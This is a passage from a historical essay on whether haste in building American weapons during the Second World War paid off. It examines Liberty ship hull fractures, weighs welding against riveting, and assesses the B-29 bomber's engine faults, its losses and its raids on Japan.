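Thompson admitted that the conversion took "some creative guesswork", but found that wide changes in his assumptions made little difference. Including ships that sank would also change little, adding fewer than 1,000 hours to the expected cost of each ship at the fleet-wide rate of one loss in about 590. The omission of the cargoes and the 26 deaths is more serious. He also gave a month of lost service the same value throughout the war, although a month in 1942 was worth more than one in 1945.

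### Rounded corners and crack stoppers

The Maritime Commission began changing the design between February and April 1943, before the Board started work. On 12 August 1943 yards received instructions to fit rounded corners to the hatches, which spread the stress over more metal. Designers also moved a ladder because its original position required an opening in the deck plates.

Other changes were meant to stop a crack after it had started. Builders separated the deck from the sides of the hull and rejoined them with riveted angle bars, known as gunwale bars, so that a crack crossing the deck would meet a break in the metal before it reached the side. From February 1944 they also cut long slots through the deck plating and riveted a steel strap over each one. The slot interrupted a crack's path, and the strap carried the load across the gap. The Board wanted four such riveted joints running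 along the middle part of each Liberty ship's deck.

These devices did not change the steel itself. In 1949 the Ship Structure Committee called them "only a defensive solution", but research had found no other remedy for existing ships. They seem to have been very effective. No ship fitted with them failed during the war, according to *Liberty Ship Fatigue Failures*, a UNC Charlotte teaching case based on research by the historian Christopher Tassava.

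Modifying finished ships was slow and expensive. By Sinclair's account, about 1,000 Liberty ships were modified after completion. Each spent time in a yard when it could have been carrying cargo, and in June 1944 the Board reported that the work was going only as fast as military needs allowed. By January 1944, a year after the *Schenectady* broke, many more welded ships were at sea in winter, and Class I fractures reached their monthly peak of 20.

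The Truman Committee saw signs of progress in its casualty tables. The 1,733 welded ships of all types delivered before July 1943 had 553 fracture incidents, about 32 per hundred ships. For ships delivered later, the rate up to 1 May 1944 was 9.4 per hundred. The committee acknowledged that the later ships had served for less time, but thought they were better even allowing for this.

That allowance has to be large because, judging by the delivery figures for 1942 and 1943, the earlier ships had been in service for about 16 months on average and the later ones for about five. Thompson found no clear sign that a ship's monthly risk of fracture changed with age. If the risk stayed constant, unimproved ships would have had about ten incidents per hundred ships in five months. The later ships did spend more of their service in winter, when most fractures happened, so they may have been somewhat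 sounder than this rough calculation implies. The fall from 32 to 9.4 incidents per hundred ships is still weak evidence that the changes worked.

Thompson's estimate is better evidence because it accounts for length of service. For a Calship vessel that took 350,000 hours of direct labour and served for 2.5 years, the predicted risk fell from a third to about a tenth with the design changes of spring 1943. But supervision and welding practice were improving at about the same time, and his method cannot fully separate their effects from the effect of the design changes.

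### Bad welding or bad design?

The people responsible for the ships disagreed about what caused the fractures. *Weak Seams* (Tassava, 2003) reports that engineers blamed poor work by welders and wanted more authority over the shipyard workforce. Maritime Commission administrators rejected this. They assumed the fractures had several causes and chose practical measures: better training, changes to weak points in the design, and reinforcement. Tassava credits these measures, especially the reinforcement, with ending the widespread fractures.

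Some evidence supported the engineers. The Board found that yards had adequate plans for the order in which to weld a ship, but early in the war had generally disregarded them whenever they seemed to slow production. The Truman Committee reported that yards had learned from experience that attention to such details saved time overall. Yards also had too few competent supervisors and inspectors, and some welders faked their work.

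The Board nevertheless put more of the blame on design. UNC Charlotte, drawing on Tassava, gives the Board's breakdown of 2,504 fractures up to August 1945: 25 per cent were caused by faulty workmanship alone, 20 per cent by workmanship and design together, and 55 per cent by design, where perfect welding would have done little to help. TWI reports that half of the fractures in T2 tankers, such as the *Schenectady*, began in welds away from any awkward design feature, so these ships make workmanship look more important than it was across the fleet.

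Neither side in this dispute was mainly concerned with the steel. For a time, experts also gave much attention to "locked-in" stresses, which welding leaves in a hull as the metal cools and shrinks. The Board still listed these among the possible causes in June 1944, but two years later it concluded that they had not contributed materially, and that the fractures came from notches in steel that was notch sensitive at the temperatures where the ships sailed. By then the administrators had been using rounded corners and riveted straps for years, and these measures had worked before anyone had properly explained the fractures.

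Haste is to blame only for the faults that a slower programme would have avoided. By the Board's breakdown, better workmanship could have prevented at most 45 per cent of the fractures, and some of that improvement would have taken little extra time. The square hatch corners were a design mistake that more care could have caught. As the Board pointed out, avoiding sharp corners was already good practice in riveted ships. Drawing rounded corners at the start would not have delayed the programme for long.

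The brittle steel is the hardest fault to blame on haste. A few more months of preparation in 1941 would probably not have exposed it, because the plates would still have passed the standard tests.

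## Would waiting for better ships have cost more?

The Allies lost 6.4 million deadweight tons of merchant shipping in the first half of 1942, according to *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Deadweight tons measure how much weight a ship can carry. A Liberty ship carried about 10,800, so the losses equaled nearly 600 Liberty ships. American yards delivered 151 Liberty ships in the same six months.

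Waiting for sounder ships would have made this shortage worse. How much worse depends on how long the wait would have been and which ships would have followed.

### When building overtook losses

The Maritime Commission originally planned to complete 5 million tons in 1942. In January it raised the target to 8 million, and in February President Roosevelt demanded 9 million, with 15 million to follow in 1943. The yards delivered 8.1 million tons in 1942 and 19.2 million in 1943, by the Truman Committee's count. Building nearly matched losses in July 1942 and moved ahead in September. It fell behind again in November, but exceeded losses every month from December onward, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021).

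Liberty ships made up about 70% of the American tonnage in both years. Monthly figures in *Workhorse of the Fleet*, a history of the Liberty ships (Bourneuf, 1990), show how quickly the yards sped up.

| Period | Standard Liberty ships delivered | Average days to build, final month |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 1942 | 151 | 122 |
| July–December 1942 | 391 | 55 |
| January–June 1943 | 608 | 56 |
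| July–December 1943 | 630 | 42 |
| January–June 1944 | 435 | 51 |
| July–December 1944 | 287 | 49 |

### How long a delay would have cost as much as the fractures?

The unit of comparison here is the ship-month, or one ship in service for one month. On Thompson's assumptions, and counting each lost ship as 30 months, the average war service in his sample, fractures cost:

- 103 ships with class I fractures × 2 months = 206
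- 291 ships with class II fractures × 1 month = 291
- 8 ships lost × 30 months = 240

This comes to 737 ship-months. By Thompson's estimates, repairs also took about 30 million hours of labour. If a new ship needed 500,000 hours, the same labour could have built 60 ships, which would have given 1,800 ship-months of service. That brings the total to about 2,540 ship-months.

A loss of 737 ship-months equals a delay of about eight days for each of the 2,700 Liberty ships, and a loss of 2,540 equals a delay of about four weeks. If sounder ships would have arrived later than that on average, waiting would have lost more service than the fractures did. The larger total also equals the entire service of 85 ships, about 3 per cent of the programme. An alternative that reduced the number of ships by more than 3 per cent would therefore have lost more service, even if none of its ships ever cracked.

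Both figures favour waiting because they assume the slower programme would have prevented every fracture. If it had prevented half, the break-even delay would be four days or two weeks. The eight lost ships also included other welded types. The hours spent on repairs might not have produced 60 more ships, because planners expected steel and engines, rather than yard capacity, to limit output in 1943.

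Other omissions make the harm from fractures look too small. Some ships fractured as many as five times, and Thompson puts the number of incidents at over a thousand, against the 394 damaged ships counted here. If the harm from fractures short of total loss were twice as great, the break-even delay would be about two weeks counting only lost service, and eight weeks counting repair labour as well. If each of the roughly 1,000 ships modified after completion lost two weeks of service, the break-even delay would grow by another five days.

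The count also leaves out lost cargoes and the 26 people who died when welded ships fractured. If sounder ships would have come three months later, early delivery gained 8,100 ship-months and lost about 2,540 to fractures, a net gain of about 5,560. That is about 210 ship-months for each death, or more than 17 years of one ship's service. Anyone who defends the programme has to believe that this much shipping was worth a life, which is plausible if troops would have died without the cargo.

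Treating every ship-month as equal is probably the most misleading simplification, and it understates the harm from delay. The yards had delivered 544 standard Liberty ships by the end of 1942. Had they been running one month behind, they would have delivered 462, or 15 per cent fewer, in the year when ships were scarcest. By the end of June 1944, the same lag would have reduced the total by only 2.5 per cent. Delay would have done most of its harm in 1942, but the monthly number of serious fractures did not peak until January 1944.

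### Faster ships

The Maritime Commission already had better cargo ships than the Liberty, known as C-types, and its chairman, Admiral Land, wanted to build those instead. In November 1940 he wrote that his agency was "not interested" in the slow British design. Later that month, he sent the White House estimates for both kinds of ship, each carrying 9,500 tons:

| | Simple ship | C-type |
|---|---|---|
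| Speed | 10 knots | 15–16 knots |
| Estimated cost | $1.4–1.6 million | $2.25–2.5 million |
| First delivery | 11 months | 15 months |
| Output after that | 100 a year from 27 building berths | 50 a year from 25 berths |

The faster ship could make more voyages, but not enough to close the gap. Even if ships spent no time in port, 50 C-types at 15.5 knots would carry only as much as 78 simple ships at 10 knots. Time spent loading or keeping pace with a slow convoy would reduce the C-types' speed advantage. Land didn't want the simple ship and had no reason to exaggerate its merits, so these estimates are good evidence in its favor.

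Engines were a further obstacle. C-types used steam turbines or diesels, which the Navy also needed. In December 1940 Land warned that if the Commission didn't watch its step, the merchant marine would be "The Forgotten Man" of national defence. In 1941 a Commission engineer named Flesher reported that the country could not make enough turbines and gears through 1943 even for the Navy and the existing C-type programme. He concluded that an old-fashioned piston engine was the only possible solution.

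Critics objected that slow ships would be easy to sink. A faster ship had a better chance of escaping if a submarine's first torpedo missed. In July 1941 the journalist Richard Stokes reported that members of the Commission's engineering staff were unhappy with the design, and that some people wanted to scrap the programme. Commission officials agreed that 16 knots would be desirable, but replied that dive-bombers had sunk much faster vessels. This answered only part of the objection, since submarines were the greater danger in the Atlantic. But C-types would have had to survive much longer than Liberty ships just to make up for their smaller numbers.

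The Victory ship, a faster successor to the Liberty, was not available in 1942. The Commission completed its plans during 1942 and 1943, and yards had delivered only 15 by the end of May 1944. The Truman Committee concluded that year that American industry could not have built an equal cargo capacity in C-3 or Victory ships, which the committee would otherwise have preferred. The same report criticised the Commission's inspection of the yards and its wasteful conversion of cargo ships to carry troops, so the committee was not simply defending the Commission.

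### The same ship with rivets

The Commission took less risk with the Liberty ship than the ship's reputation suggests. In January 1941 its designers drew an alternative with a straighter hull that would be easier to build. Admiral Vickery, the vice chairman, chose the British hull because shaping its frames would take only slightly more labour and because nobody had tried the new form at sea. Bourneuf traces the British hull through ships launched at Sunderland in 1935 and 1939. It was therefore newer than the Truman Committee supposed, but shipowners had used closely related designs for years. The engine resembled those that its British designers had built around 1910, so all-welded construction was the only immature technology in the ship.

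A riveted version would have removed that risk, and Canadian yards built one, the "Fort" ship. It followed almost the same British plans as the 60 welded "Ocean" ships that Britain ordered from American yards.

Builders disagreed about how much labour welding saved. The Ingalls yard in Mississippi told Time magazine that one welder could do the work of a four-man riveting team. Thompson put welding at about a third of the direct labour in a Liberty ship. If riveting the same joints took four times as many hours, the ship would need twice as much direct labour. But Ingalls was promoting its own welded ships, and British yards riveted a similar ship in 336,000 hours of direct labour. The first American ships, which were welded, and the first Canadian ships, which were riveted, each took about 600,000 hours, so inexperience probably explains more of the difference from Britain than the method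 of joining does.

Before the war, an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1937) argued that shipbuilders had perhaps gone too far in adopting welding to save weight, and that using less of it in the hull would produce better ships faster and more cheaply. This may have been right for an established yard with experienced riveters.

The new American yards did not have those riveters. According to Time, riveters had made up about 16 per cent of shipyard workers in 1918 but only about 1 per cent by the early 1940s. Welding was easier for newcomers to learn than riveting, and the British officials who ordered the Ocean ships chose welding in the United States partly "to ensure a good supply of labor". Welding also suited the yards' production methods. Workers could build large sections under good conditions and lift them into place, so about 80 per cent of a Liberty ship's steel was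 already assembled when they laid its keel. In a study of Gulf coast shipyards, Peebles also found that welding and mass production were critical to what those yards achieved.

Riveting would also have used more steel because riveted plates must overlap. Ingalls estimated that its welded ship used 16 per cent less steel. If steel limited production in 1943 and the saving was the same for a Liberty ship, riveting would have meant about 200 fewer ships that year. At 30 months of service each, those 200 ships would have provided 6,000 ship-months, more than twice the estimated loss from all the fractures. If steel was short throughout the programme, a saving of only 3 or 4 per cent would have justified welding.

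Riveted ships had other drawbacks that fracture statistics don't measure. Land told the Truman Committee that they leaked and that yards had to replace rivets whenever the ships docked. He also said that welded ships were much more likely to reach port after a bomb or torpedo hit. He gave no figures for this claim, and his agency had built the welded ships, so it is weaker evidence than the steel saving.

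Bethlehem-Fairfield in Baltimore, however, riveted the seams between its hull plates, welded the frames to the plates, and still completed a ship in an average of 53.8 days, compared with 62.0 for all the yards. Its ships also cracked less than half as often as the average. The two fastest yards took 41 and 45 days, so riveted seams may have slowed construction somewhat, but they did not prevent mass production.

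Other yards might have struggled to copy Baltimore's methods in full because they were equipped for welding. Adding a few riveted seams to each ship would have been much easier. Even the *Robert E. Peary*, which a California yard launched in under five days as a publicity stunt, contained 23,045 rivets. A mostly welded ship, built from the start with riveted joints to stop cracks, would probably have been better than either the original Liberty ship or a fully riveted one.

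### Waiting for better steel

Waiting to weld ships until mills could supply suitable steel would have taken far longer than four weeks. The Truman Committee said there had not been time for extensive research into the best steel for welded ships. In the summer of 1944, it could still say only that it believed the industry would "ultimately" produce one. Waiting would therefore have meant riveting ships for most or all of the war.

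Engineers would also have learned less by waiting than they did by building. The Board of Investigation began more than thirty research projects because ships were cracking. If a ministry had postponed welding in 1941, it would not have known which property of the steel to improve.

### Stricter inspection

The actual programme looks worst when compared with one that had better inspection. The Truman Committee received complaints about most of the yards. It found that inspection had often been too lax and that superiors had sometimes failed to support the Commission's inspectors. Inspectors' pay was also too low to attract experienced people. Raising it would have cost money but would not have delayed any ships.

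Inspection could have prevented at most the 45 per cent of fractures that involved poor workmanship. Preventing all of these would have justified delaying each ship by about four days, counting only lost service, or about 13 days if repair labour is included. Preventing half of them would still have justified a delay of two days.

Requiring better work might not have delayed the ships at all, since the yards found that careful work saved time overall. New yards could not hire or train hundreds of skilled inspectors at once, so some bad work was unavoidable in 1942. But the existing inspectors could have been given the authority to reject it even before more were found.

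### What the planners could have known

The break-even figures use a fracture record that nobody had in 1941. But the planners had Land's estimate that each building berth would produce only about half as many C-types as simple ships, and they knew that riveters were scarce and that welding saved steel. On that evidence, welding would still have been the better choice even if it had disabled a far larger share of the fleet. The Commission also described the Liberty to Congress as a "five-year" vessel, so it did not expect to lose decades of service if one broke.

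The planners could not rule out a flaw shared across the ships that was much worse than the one they got. They had some reassurance from large welded tankers, which had been in service for several years. The Ocean ships might have served as a trial of the new construction, but American yards laid the first Liberty keel in April 1941, six months before the first Ocean ship was ready. By the time that ship had crossed the Atlantic, early in 1942, the Liberty programme was already committed to welding. The planners were relying on limited experience with other kinds of ship, and their gamble was reasonable mainly because the alternatives would have produced so much less.

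### Could the fixes have come sooner?

Naval Gazing considers it beyond dispute that the design risks were good ones, and says the Commission dealt with the problems "pretty quickly". The decision to weld holds up against the alternatives, but the claim about speed is more doubtful. Seven months passed between the *Schenectady*'s fracture in January 1943 and the order for rounded hatch corners. From February to July, yards delivered 638 standard Liberty ships. Some were too close to completion to change, but an order in the spring could have reached several hundred ships before they entered service, reducing the number that needed a retrofit.

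The yards changed the hatch corners in the second half of 1943 and still built more ships than in the first half. The Truman Committee did think that a policy of "no changes" had helped the yards build so fast. Edgar Kaiser, who represented the Oregon yard, testified that altering a ship on the production line could leave five or six thousand people with nothing to do, but he was explaining why yards did not convert individual ships to carry troops. A new hatch corner for every ship would have interrupted the work once, after which the yards could have repeated it like any other part.

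### Did the Liberty ships save the Allies?

The Engines of Our Ingenuity, an American radio series, makes the popular case for the programme: submarines sank more shipping than the United States built in 1942, output almost doubled in 1943, and "The Liberty Ship saved us." Its figures are higher than the Truman Committee's for both years, and it does not specify the kind of ton. The committee's figures still support part of the claim. At the early 1942 rate of loss, the Allies would have lost 12.8 million tons a year. The United States delivered 19.2 million tons in 1943, over 6 million more than that, and 13.8 million tons of the 1943 total were Liberty ships.

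But the Allies also became better at protecting their ships and sinking submarines. Naval Gazing credits both shipbuilding and these improvements with keeping construction ahead of losses for good. The yards did not have to replace ships that reached port safely, so shipbuilding alone does not explain the fleet's growth.

Even if the Liberty ships were indispensable, a somewhat slower programme might have been enough. If riveting had reduced Liberty output by 16 per cent in 1943, American yards would still have delivered about 17 million tons, well above the early-1942 rate of loss. The Allies would probably still have overcome the shortage, but moved less cargo and delayed or reduced some operations. Those setbacks would have been serious enough to justify welding, whether or not the war depended on it.

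### After the emergency

The case for speed weakened during 1943. By the middle of the year, shipbuilding had exceeded losses for more than six months. Ships were still valuable because the growing armies overseas needed more supplies, but the fleet was no longer shrinking by autumn, when an inspector might hold back a badly welded ship.

The Commission moved towards better ships as the emergency eased. Monthly deliveries of standard Liberty ships fell from 118 in December 1943 to 44 a year later, as yards changed over to Victory ships and other types. The Commission could hardly have made that change much earlier, because the Victory design was new and turbines had been scarce. Stronger inspection and earlier changes to the hatch corners did not depend on the new design or on the supply of turbines.

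## Did rushing the B-29 bomber pay?

The US Army ordered more than 1,500 B-29s before one had flown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29’s Battle of Kansas* (2012). Unlike the Liberty ship, the B-29 was almost entirely new. Its makers designed it, built its factories, tested it and trained its crews at the same time. Rushing it gave the United States a bomber that could reach Japan in 1944. The first raids, from China, achieved little, but later raids from the Mariana Islands in the Pacific burned much of urban Japan.

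### An order before the first flight

In June 1939 a board appointed by General Henry Arnold, who led the Army's air arm, recommended a bomber with a much longer range than any in service. Planners expected Britain to fall if war came, and wanted an aircraft that could fly from American bases to defend the Western Hemisphere. In August 1940 Arnold forwarded a contract with Boeing for two prototypes, at just over $3.6 million, according to Ortensie's *“Battle of Kansas” and the Birth of the Superfortress*. Boeing broke ground for a B-29 factory in Wichita, Kansas, in June 1941, and part of it was operating a year later. The first prototype flew on 21 September 1942.

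The crew worked in pressurised cabins and aimed the guns by remote control, through a computer that allowed for range, wind and the target's movement. The wing was long and narrow, with large flaps to keep take-off and landing speeds reasonable. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that each major feature might ordinarily have taken five years to test. Yet HistoryNet notes that the airframe needed very few changes. Boeing had already built a pressurised airliner, so the pressurised cabins, though unusual, were among the bomber's better understood features.

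The B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, or about $800,000 for each of the 3,763 bombers the Army had accepted by August 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion.

The military case for hurrying was strong. In April 1941 American strategists concluded that the country could not win a war against Japan without bombing its home islands, and no bomber in service had the range. But Arnold also hoped to prove the need for an independent air force before the war ended, as Prichard (2022) describes in *Part 1* of a case study for the Twentieth Air Force. That hope gave Arnold a personal deadline and a reason to overestimate what the bomber would achieve if he met it.

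### Why the engines caught fire

Each B-29 had four 2,200-horsepower Wright R-3350 engines. The R-3350 had 18 cylinders in two circular rows, one behind the other, and relied on passing air to cool them. The front cylinders released their exhaust forwards into a metal ring, which heated the air before it reached the cylinders. If the ring cracked, flames blew back onto the cylinder heads and could destroy the valves.

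Fires also started inside the engine. Fuel and air mixed unevenly, and a cylinder that received too little fuel could backfire into the intake pipes, where unburned fuel collected. Oil leaked from joints loosened by vibration. Many large engine parts were made of magnesium, which burns white-hot. A magnesium fire could burn through the metal barrier behind the engine and melt the main beam of the wing.

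Haste explains only part of the engine's problems. Wright first ran the R-3350 in 1937 but gave priority to models that were already selling, and had built only about two dozen working R-3350s by 1942. In 1941 the company suddenly had to plan for more than 30,000. Serious testing between 1937 and 1940 would not have delayed any bombers, because none existed yet. In that respect the engine resembles the neglected Mark 14 torpedo more than the Liberty ship.

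A simple check was enough to find some faults. The gears that made the propellers turn more slowly than the engines kept failing, and Wright tried one repair after another until somebody measured a set and found that an automatic drill at the New Jersey factory was boring the holes in the wrong places. The failures stopped after machinists drilled the holes accurately.

In other cases, haste did cause the defect. Army engineers investigating engine failures in 1944 traced burned valves to loose inserts made of faulty material. They blamed the defect on the "pressure that has been brought to bear on the contractor" to meet deliveries.

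### A backup with the same engine

The Army also ordered a second very long-range bomber, the Consolidated B-32, in case the B-29 failed. A backup protects best when it does not share the original's likely faults, but both bombers used the R-3350 engine. All the companies that competed with Boeing, including Consolidated, had specified it because no other engine offered the same power and fuel economy. The B-32 could therefore have replaced a B-29 with a bad wing or unworkable guns, but if the engine had proved unworkable, neither bomber could have flown.

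The B-32 also arrived too late to be much use as a substitute. *Aircraft and Equipment*, the production section of the Army's wartime statistics, records 16 B-32s accepted in 1944 and a total of 118 by the end of the war, compared with 1,161 B-29s accepted in 1944 alone. The small number does not prove that ordering the B-32 was a mistake, because a backup can be worth having even if it is never needed. But if the B-29 had failed in early 1944, the Army would have had no replacement that year.

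A second source of engines, Chrysler's Dodge division, proved more useful. Its large Chicago factory came to build the best R-3350s available. This protected the programme against Wright's poor workmanship, but not against faults in the engine's basic design.

### From the Seattle crash to the "Battle of Kansas"

Engine trouble appeared as soon as test flights began. On 18 February 1943 the second prototype caught fire near Seattle and crashed into a meat-packing plant, killing all 11 people aboard and 20 on the ground. Ortensie attributes the crash to fires in two engines. According to HistoryNet, the crew had already put out an engine fire, and the fatal fire began when fuel leaked into the wing from a badly designed filler and test equipment touching a hot exhaust pipe ignited it. Inquiries ordered by Arnold and Senator Harry Truman found the engines defective and Wright's quality control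 unacceptable.

The Army considered cancelling the B-29 but carried on. The factories and partly trained workforce were a reason to continue, since a new design would have had to start without them, but the money already spent was not. After the crash, the Army probably should have continued while putting far more effort into the engine. Arnold did create a special team to supervise testing, training and production.

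Meanwhile, the factories were turning out aircraft that were unfit for combat. Engineers kept finding faults, and workers corrected some on the production line, but it was hard to pass each change between the four plants where Boeing, Bell and Martin were building the bomber. The Army began flying new B-29s straight to modification centres, which soon had more than they could handle. In January 1944 only 16 of 97 completed aircraft were serviceable.

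By then President Roosevelt had promised the Chinese leader Chiang Kai-shek, at the Cairo Conference in November 1943, that B-29s would bomb Japan from China by the following spring. He made the promise because he feared that China might leave the war. Fewer than 100 of the bombers existed and fewer than 70 pilots had qualified to fly them. A month before the conference, Roosevelt had complained that "we are falling down in our promises every single time".

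Arnold visited Kansas on 9 March 1944 and found no B-29 ready for combat. He called the situation "a disgrace to the Army Air Forces", as Prichard recounts, and gave the bomber priority over every other Army aircraft. Boeing sent 600 workers, who joined Army mechanics in rebuilding aircraft outdoors in winter, sometimes in cold so severe that they had to warm up after 20 minutes. They strengthened structures, resoldered thousands of electrical connections, replaced rudders and fitted newer engines. By 15 April, 150 aircraft were ready.

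This effort, known as the Battle of Kansas, was a large retrofit of aircraft that had never entered service. Concurrency had delivered bombers early, but most were of no use until mechanics had partly rebuilt them. Haste therefore saved much less time than the production dates suggest. The work also took skilled people and parts from other aircraft programmes, and the B-29's loss figures do not reflect this.

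### What the loss figures count

The *Statistical Digest* of the Army Air Forces (1945) shows 414 B-29s lost on combat missions against Japan, with 147 lost to enemy fighters or antiaircraft fire and 267 listed only under "other causes". XX Bomber Command, which flew from India and China, lost 80, including 29 to the enemy. XXI Bomber Command, in the Marianas, lost 334, including 118 to the enemy. Histories often give the same totals, as HistoryNet does, but attribute the 267 to engine fires, crashes and other accidents.

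The record doesn't fully support the popular description of these losses. Some of the 414 B-29s lost were attacking targets outside Japan. "Other causes" also covers more than engine failure, so Air & Space Forces Magazine's statement that engines brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did is unproven. Safety investigators attributed 14 of 29 crashes by May 1944 to the engines and related systems. If the same share applied to the 267 B-29s lost to other causes, engines would account for about 129 losses, slightly fewer than the enemy caused.

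The figure of 414 also excludes aircraft lost outside combat missions. The two commands lost 88 more B-29s that way, for a total of 502. Another 260 were lost in the United States, where crews trained, and ten more were lost overseas or on the way there. This brings the total to 772, about a fifth of the B-29s built.

Older bombers crashed too, so only the B-29's losses beyond theirs should be attributed to its defects. The *Digest* lists combat flying hours as well as losses, so the bombers can be roughly compared.

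| Aircraft and period | Combat hours | Lost to "other causes" | Losses per 1,000 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B-29s, XX Command, June–August 1944 | 5,311 | 21 | 3.95 |
| B-29s, XX Command, September–December 1944 | 13,668 | 24 | 1.76 |
| B-29s, XX Command, January–March 1945 | 17,192 | 6 | 0.35 |
| B-29s, XXI Command, November 1944–February 1945 | 30,496 | 53 | 1.74 |
| B-29s, XXI Command, March–August 1945 | 377,792 | 163 | 0.43 |
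| Older heavy bombers, Mediterranean, 1942–45 | 1,197,863 | 606 | 0.51 |
| Older heavy bombers, Far East Air Forces, 1941–45 | 525,616 | 184 | 0.35 |

In its first three months of combat, the B-29 was roughly eight to eleven times as likely as older bombers, per hour flown, to be lost for reasons other than enemy action. By the spring of 1945, its rate of such losses was about the same as theirs. Better engines helped, as did better flying techniques, such as staying level after take-off to gain speed and cool the engines before climbing. From March 1945, the Marianas force also flew many attacks at low level, which reduced the strain on the engines by avoiding a long climb with a heavy load.

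If B-29s on combat missions had been lost to other causes at the older bombers' rates, between 156 and 225 would have been lost. The actual figure was 267, which implies that roughly 40 to 110 were lost on these missions because the aircraft was immature, or 1 to 3 per cent of all B-29s built. This is probably an underestimate, because B-29 missions were long and so involved fewer dangerous, overloaded take-offs per hour flown. The calculation also leaves out training crashes and the months that aircraft spent under modification. Still, crashes in combat service were a small part of the programme's cost compared with building and supplying the force.

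### The raids from China

The first raids went badly. On 5 June 1944, 98 B-29s set out to bomb a railway yard in Bangkok. Fewer than two dozen bombs hit the yard, and five aircraft crashed on landing. Ten days later, 68 took off for the steelworks at Yawata in southern Japan. Ortensie reports that 47 reached the target and did only slight damage, and that operational failures caused most of the seven losses.

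The main problem was fuel, and a reliable engine would not have solved it. Japan had cut the only road from India to China, so everything had to cross the Himalayas by air. General Curtis LeMay, who took over XX Bomber Command in August, recalled that a B-29 made seven trips to stockpile fuel for one combat mission. By the *Digest*'s figures, only 30 per cent of the command's flying hours in 1944 were in combat. In the Marianas, where ships delivered the fuel, the share was 84 per cent.

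XX Bomber Command flew 3,058 sorties on 49 missions between June 1944 and March 1945, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Many were against targets outside Japan. B-29s dropped 147,000 tons of bombs on the home islands, of which aircraft based in China dropped only about 800 tons, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 11,000 tons for the China-based aircraft, but that is about 3.6 tons for every sortie the command flew, so the figure probably includes attacks outside Japan.

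The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the government set up to assess the effects of bombing, concluded that the raids' results "did not warrant the diversion of effort entailed". It thought that American squadrons already in China could have made better use of the fuel by attacking shipping and supporting ground troops. However, the raids damaged Manchurian steel plants more severely than aerial photographs had suggested, and attacks on Formosa supported the American landing in the Philippines.

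The Survey made this judgement with hindsight, but planners could have foreseen much of it. They knew that supplies for China had to go by air and were already scarce. They also had an alternative: in October 1943 General George Kenney proposed flying the B-29s from northern Australia to attack Japan's oil supplies in the Dutch East Indies, and told Arnold that suitable runways were available. Roosevelt had a political reason to prefer China. But sending unreliable bombers there was justified only if the raids helped China more than other uses of the fuel could have, and the evidence for that was weak.

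Defenders of the early deployment can point to the experience gained from it. XX Command's rate of loss to other causes had fallen from 3.95 aircraft per 1,000 combat hours at the start to 1.76 by November 1944, when XXI Bomber Command began combat at close to the lower rate. At the higher rate, XXI Bomber Command would have lost about 12 more aircraft in its first 5,300 combat hours. Some of the improvement came from later production models. The Survey accepted that crews needed combat experience, but argued that they could have gained it from bases that were easier to supply.

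The XXI Command was slower to learn from the bombing failures. It began with the same high-altitude precision attacks that had worked badly from China, and continued them for months despite poor results. LeMay had experimented with firebombing in China and used it on a large scale after taking charge in the Marianas in January 1945. So the early raids contributed to the later campaign, although the Air Forces might have learned as much from a smaller trial.

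### What if the B-29 had arrived later?

American forces landed in the Marianas in June 1944, and XXI Bomber Command began setting up there in October. A programme six months slower would have had its first 150 combat-ready aircraft in mid-October, in time for the new airfields. The delay would first have meant losing the China campaign, but its larger effect would have come later, when fewer aircraft were available.

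If deliveries had followed the same pattern but started later, the Army would have accepted the following numbers of B-29s.

| Date | Actual | Six months later | Twelve months later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of October 1944 | 903 | 317 | 42 |
| End of February 1945 | 1,737 | 656 | 206 |
| End of July 1945 | 3,444 | 1,477 | 562 |

A six-month delay would have left the Army with about 40 per cent as many B-29s when the great fire raids began in March 1945, and a twelve-month delay with 12 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because a more mature design would have needed less rebuilding and production could have risen faster. On these figures, the last six months of haste also seem to have mattered less than the six before them. A shorter delay to fix the engine would mainly have meant losing raids that achieved little.

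The atomic attacks needed only a few aircraft, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only the B-29 could deliver the bombs. Even on the twelve-month schedule, combat-ready B-29s would have been available nearly four months before Hiroshima, though with little time to solve any remaining problems.

Historians disagree about why Japan surrendered, so it is unclear whether any of this would have prolonged the war. *Hitting Home*, a US Air Force history, says strategic bombing contributed "very heavily" to the decision and spared both sides an invasion. Walter Boyne's article in Air & Space Forces Magazine says the two atomic bombs were decisive. The Soviet Union also declared war two days after Hiroshima, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the strategic bombing or the atomic bombs.

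The Strategic Bombing Survey gives more weight to the blockade. By March 1945, before the heavy raids on the home islands, Japan had lost the use of its fleet and much of its merchant shipping, and the blockade was already strangling its economy. The Survey also concluded that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. But this conclusion assumed continued conventional air attacks, so it does not show that the B-29 was unnecessary.

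Early delivery could have saved many lives across Asia and the Pacific if the bombing shortened the war by even a few months. Most of that benefit disappears if blockade and Soviet entry would have brought surrender at about the same time. The people who ordered the bomber in 1941 and 1942 could not know which would be true or when the war would end, but they knew they had no other way to attack Japan's industry from long range. Ordering early was therefore reasonable, though the same argument does not justify neglecting the engine or basing the bomber in China.

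### Can the bombing of cities count as a benefit?

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that nine months of air attack, including the atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 Japanese civilians and injured nearly 480,000 more. The first major fire raid on Tokyo, on 9 March 1945, caused about 185,000 of these casualties. Defenders of the raids argue that a longer war or an invasion would have killed more people. Critics answer that deliberately burning civilians is wrong even if it hastens victory.

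The earlier decision rule cannot resolve this dispute because it counts each extra month of service as a gain. Someone who considers the fire raids wrong would count those months as a harm. On that view, the engine faults may even have saved lives by delaying the bombing.

The B-29 also had uses that are less open to this objection. Its crews flew 2,000 sorties against airfields used for suicide attacks on American ships. After April 1945, mines accounted for half of all the Japanese merchant ships sunk or damaged, and B-29s dropped most of those mines. A critic of the fire raids could still count these as benefits of having the bomber in time, though a blockade by mines also starves civilians if it lasts long enough.

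## Why did one naval fuze succeed and another fail?

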